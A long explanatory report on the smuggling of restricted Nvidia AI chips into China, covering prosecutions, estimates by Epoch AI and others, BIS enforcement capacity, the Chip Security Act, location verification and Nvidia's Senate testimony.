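- Prosecutors accuse Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English of discussing how to move banned chips to China through front companies. In encrypted messages Zheng warned Kelly not to mention China, according to TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown*. Messages of this kind do not establish how many chips arrived.
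- In November 2026 a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites the joint statement in reporting that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by mid-November 2026. The two departments valued the semiconductors in these cases at billions of dollars but did not give a number of chips for Megaspeed.

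### How Epoch AI reaches 660,000

Estimating the total number of smuggled chips requires guessing how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. It gives a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

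The study estimates the total in two ways. One starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. The researchers listed cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists had described diverted or missing chips. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power. Two other entries, totaling about 15,600 chips, match the $390 million Singapore fraud case, although that case does not establish where the servers went.

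The researchers then allow for exaggeration. They assume that China received between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Super Micro servers and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. They also take about 20 per cent off the whole list in case the reports are wrong. They then divide by the share of smuggling they think has come to light, with a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent (one of the study's notes gives 10 to 60). A computer repeats the calculation many times with random values from each range.

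In a rough calculation with middle values, counting three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the others gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Taking off 20 per cent leaves about 150,000, and dividing that by a detection rate of 25 per cent gives 600,000. The median in Epoch AI's simulation is 530,000. With the same evidence, the rough total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and 190,000 at 80 per cent.

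The detection rate matters more than anything in the indictments, and the evidence for it is thin. The researchers based their 25 per cent rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect roughly a quarter to a third of cases. They argue that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. The government also knows about some cases long before the public does. BIS, for example, had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the front company well before the indictment.

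Epoch AI's estimate also depends partly on Bloomberg's reporting about Megaspeed, so citing it as confirmation of that reporting is circular. Without Megaspeed, the rough calculation gives about 435,000 instead of 600,000. The final figure would fall by less, because the other method does not use Megaspeed.

That method starts from sellers inside China. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising banned chips online, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, which it puts between 204 and 12,000. For 2024, middle values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips give roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so it scales this example up to about 145,000. It allows for larger dealers between April and July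 2025, when the US had stopped H20 sales and demand for smuggled chips rose. The method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The final estimate combines the two results, with more weight on the one based on diversion because some of its cases have figures from indictments. The two medians are fairly close, but this is modest support at best, because both ranges are very wide and several cases appear in both estimates. Shops that advertise chips may also not have them, or several shops may be offering the same stock.

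### Other counts

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The medians below are from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
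| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The three estimates differ less in the number of chips than in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were recent models. They are also not independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its model of Chinese sellers largely from CNAS.

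The former officials did not specify chip models, so their figure of 25,000 can only be compared with the column for chips. It falls within the CNAS range for 2024 but well below Epoch AI's. The officials may have been counting chips for which the government had specific evidence, while both research groups tried to include undetected chips. Even so, the Super Micro case makes 25,000 look too low for the end of 2025. If most of the servers in that case went to China, as prosecutors allege, they alone carried about 40,000 chips.

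Researchers who count only documented chips get very small numbers. In September 2026 C4ADS reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip, $13.4 million would buy around 440 more. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, since it counted only chips named in the records. But Chinese government records show who bought the 56 chips, while the much larger Megaspeed figure lacks evidence of a buyer in China.

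## Whether the US can enforce the rules: staff, money and arguments to December 2026

In 2024 BIS had funding for 247 enforcement positions to police exports of every product it controls, from firearms to supercomputers. Some critics think the agency could catch far more smugglers with more staff. Others want the chips to transmit their location, and some doubt that export controls on hardware can work at all.

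### Staff and money

*Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, shows that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, while its budget roughly doubled to about $190 million. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects American communications networks and cars from hostile foreign technology, work that is separate from export controls.

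| | 2013 | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and rule-writing positions | 217 | 218 (2024) | +0.5% |
| Enforcement positions | 171 | 247 (2024) | +44% |
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (2023) | +53% |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 (2023) | +46% |

Enforcement staff therefore grew about as fast as the number of checks, while licensing staff handled 50% more applications with one extra position. GAO also found that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016. Officials showed the auditors a 2024 assessment that called for more staff, but not the model behind its figures. This makes it hard to judge whether a budget request is the right size.

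In March 2025 the Trump administration blocked about $20 million of the agency's funds, roughly a tenth of its annual budget. But it later requested $303 million for fiscal 2026, and Congress granted $235 million, 23 per cent more than the year before. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, a trade lawyer's summary (Torres, 2026), lists nearly 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers stationed abroad.

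*Export Controls Are Entering a New Era* (Torres, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the 2027 request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 enforcement positions. Torres's April summary had put the enforcement request at $255 million. The difference may come from how BIS divides shared costs. Both figures are requests, and Congress granted less than four-fifths of what the administration wanted for 2026.

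The agency also has to hire more people. By April 2026 it had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 per cent of its staff, according to federal personnel figures that Bloomberg reported. That implies it had about 430 employees left, so filling 1,077 positions would require two and a half times as many. A person familiar with the agency told Bloomberg that it aimed to add 100 staff by July, only enough to replace those it had lost.

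### What the agents do

BIS's special agents investigate suspected violations and can detain or seize shipments. The agency does some end-use checks before granting a licence, to see whether the buyer is a real business, and others after delivery. The 1,509 checks in 2023 covered all kinds of controlled products, so only some of them can have involved AI chips.

An inspector at a data centre compares the serial numbers on a sample of machines with a list of what should be there, but BIS often lacks a good list. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that export filings record what a company has received over time, and most buyers don't have to keep an inventory of what they still hold.

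Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines they had already sent to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present and testing whether the machines run. These precautions would probably have exposed the replicas, but would make each visit longer.

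Kessler cites the rise in BIS penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 as evidence of tougher enforcement. But the largest recent penalties did not involve smuggled AI chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Applied Materials had to pay $252 million, twice the value of the chipmaking equipment it had illegally shipped to China through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence paid $95 million over chip-design software. Fines like these probably frighten big American companies, but a front company in Malaysia with no assets has much less to fear.

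### Slow licences

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that nearly a fifth of the staff in the agency's licensing unit had left, including at least 15 licensing officers, and 10 of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. The story drew on more than 20 unnamed people. Bloomberg Law published it as *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), and TTNews carried the full text as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

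The number of licences BIS processed fell by about 25 per cent in 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that its members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of that year for licences to ship to allies such as Canada and Japan. The average in fiscal 2023 was 38 days, but that figure covers applications from every industry, so the wait for chip companies may not have doubled.

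The person familiar with the agency blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent fall in applications. If licensing stopped completely during the shutdown, the agency had 12 per cent less time to handle 15 per cent fewer applications. That would mean about 25 per cent fewer licences, which could explain the whole decline. But the shutdown began in October, so it cannot explain long waits in the first half of the year.

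Bloomberg's sources gave other explanations for those. They said officials had told licensing staff to suspend all processing soon after Trump took office, and the pause lasted for months. Kessler then insisted on reviewing nearly every licence, with the power to veto it, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, often demanded to make the final decision. The person familiar with the agency said the account of Lutnick's role was false and denied that closer control had caused a backlog.

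Slow licensing is a separate problem from weak policing, because smugglers don't apply for licences and a company that waits 76 days for one is obeying the rules. But the licensing unit also writes the rules, and it has lost many of its experienced staff. It now has to review applications to send AI chips to the five countries covered by the November 2026 rule as well.

### The CBS News allegations

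In November 2026, CBS News reported former officials' claims that the Commerce Department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, 2026). On 3 December, it reported that interference from Lutnick and others had so frustrated Commerce investigators in 2025 that they began passing cases to the FBI (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped, according to extracts in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

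Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). The Commerce Department told Axios that it consistently works with the Justice Department to bring cases to a successful end, and that Kessler had "made export controls stronger than ever". But in *GOP "hunger" to remove Lutnick rises in the Senate*, Caputo and Kight (2026) cite a senior administration official who said that Commerce had rebuffed FBI agents who wanted to interview Kessler as a witness, and that the agents finally spoke to him in recent weeks. The official still works in government, so is less likely to be a disgruntled former employee, but is anonymous and may have rivals at Commerce.

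Some enforcement continued in 2025. BIS agents interviewed Megaspeed's Alice Huang in June, and prosecutors brought smuggling charges in November. The former officials may still be right, because the charges could have come from cases that investigators had passed to the FBI. Cases may also have stalled because investigators were overworked, since Kessler told Congress in July that they had more leads than they could handle. Internal records of who put each case on hold, and why, could help show whether interference or overwork stalled it.

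Hilden reports in *Knives out as GOP senator demands Trump official 'immediately resign'* that Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee, then refused, then offered a transcribed interview instead of a public hearing. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, also summoned Kessler and demanded that the department keep its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed. On 3 December the committee voted unanimously to authorise a subpoena in case Lutnick fails to appear on 17 December.

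### More agents and better records

If BIS investigators already have more leads than they can follow, new agents could start on cases immediately. Gregory Allen, who studies export controls at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Bloomberg that failing to invest in the agency was "penny-wise and pound-foolish". Senators alarmed by another large smuggling case wrote to Lutnick in March 2026, calling for "stronger and more creative approaches" to enforcement (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026).

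More agents would help less once the chips are abroad. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment and usually extradition. Tracing a chip through several foreign companies requires their records and often help from their governments. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would not fully close the agency's resource gap. They favour checks by exporters or independent auditors, under an accreditation system that does not yet exist.

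One of their proposals is the random return request, in which BIS would pick a chip by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip that had gone to China would be hard to return in time. The burden on honest owners should be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found a replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year.

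Random sampling works very well against large diversions. Suppose 50,000 of the 136,000 processors Megaspeed imported really had gone to China. If BIS had asked for ten at random, the chance that all ten were still in place would have been about 1 per cent. Small diversions are harder to catch. If one chip in a hundred were missing, BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. BIS would also need a register of serial numbers and owners, which Avellar and Grunewald propose it create.

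### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Location verification would let BIS check chips without visiting them. A trusted server at a known place sends a short message to the chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the message may have taken a roundabout route.

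Developers have already made a rudimentary version work on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Kessler described a $179 million increase in enforcement funding.

The method works only when a chip is installed and online, so it would not detect a theft from a warehouse or a diversion during shipping. Smugglers could also use unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer to a server than it is, or take control of one of the servers. A dense network of servers near high-risk countries would make this harder. The system probably can't locate chips already in China, since their owners have no reason to install the software.

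Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism need not be location verification. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, quotes the bill's definition, which also includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. The bill's text seems to let the department require surprise visits, but does not oblige it to.

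The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill and has called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster wants the bill to pass, but the working prototype and Nvidia's development of similar software make his account believable.

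In early December 2026 the bill was still not law, and its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members of Scott's committee want the defence package to include a group of bills that would restrict chip sales to China, and Scott endorsed those bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

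### Nvidia's case

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has abandoned his 2025 position that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang argues that smuggling is too complex for any company to stop alone. This is reasonable up to a point, since Nvidia cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia or seize a shipment. Huang also lists steps the company has taken, including appointing a chief compliance officer and setting up a board committee on export controls.

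He testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. But a seller who deliberately ignores warning signs also breaks the rules. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren made this point in a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, and argued that Nvidia cannot outsource its duty to check customers. They cited Gao and Hawkins's 2025 story on the Singapore fraud case.

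Jensen Huang's judgement of Megaspeed is especially open to question because he had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). When senators raised the relationship at the hearing, he testified that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

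Nvidia has also confirmed that it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. Huang told the committee that the company had "developed and deployed" technology to help detect smuggling. That technology, called Fleet Intelligence, appears to be the same product. Nvidia announced the software as opt-in, and smugglers have no reason to opt in. It could still help honest data centre operators prove that their chips are where they should be, and if most owners used it, those who refused would attract attention.

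### Whether chip controls leak too much to work

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most sceptical case in November 2024. In *Whack-a-Chip*, they argue that limits on chips are a "leaky" way to limit AI. The Chinese company Tencent had just released Hunyuan-Large, one of the best open models of the time, and said it had trained it on H20s, which were then legal to sell to China. Tencent made up for the weaker chips with efficient software that used only part of the model and lower-precision numbers for each calculation, and spread the work over many linked chips. If a legal chip is good enough, even perfect enforcement of the ban on better ones would achieve little.

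The researchers also found signs that Chinese developers were using banned chips. Tencent reported using A100s for an image model, and a team it had worked with used eight H100s for a video-game model. This is weak evidence of large-scale smuggling, because Chinese companies could buy A100s legally until 2022 and eight H100s fit in a single server.

The finding about the H20 is a criticism of which chips the US restricted, and the government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Efficient software also helps American developers, who can run it on more and better chips. A ban that some companies evade can therefore still hold Chinese companies back, but by less than its designers hoped. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Stopping all smuggling would have removed that third, but Chinese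 companies would still have had the chips they bought legally, made at home or rented abroad.
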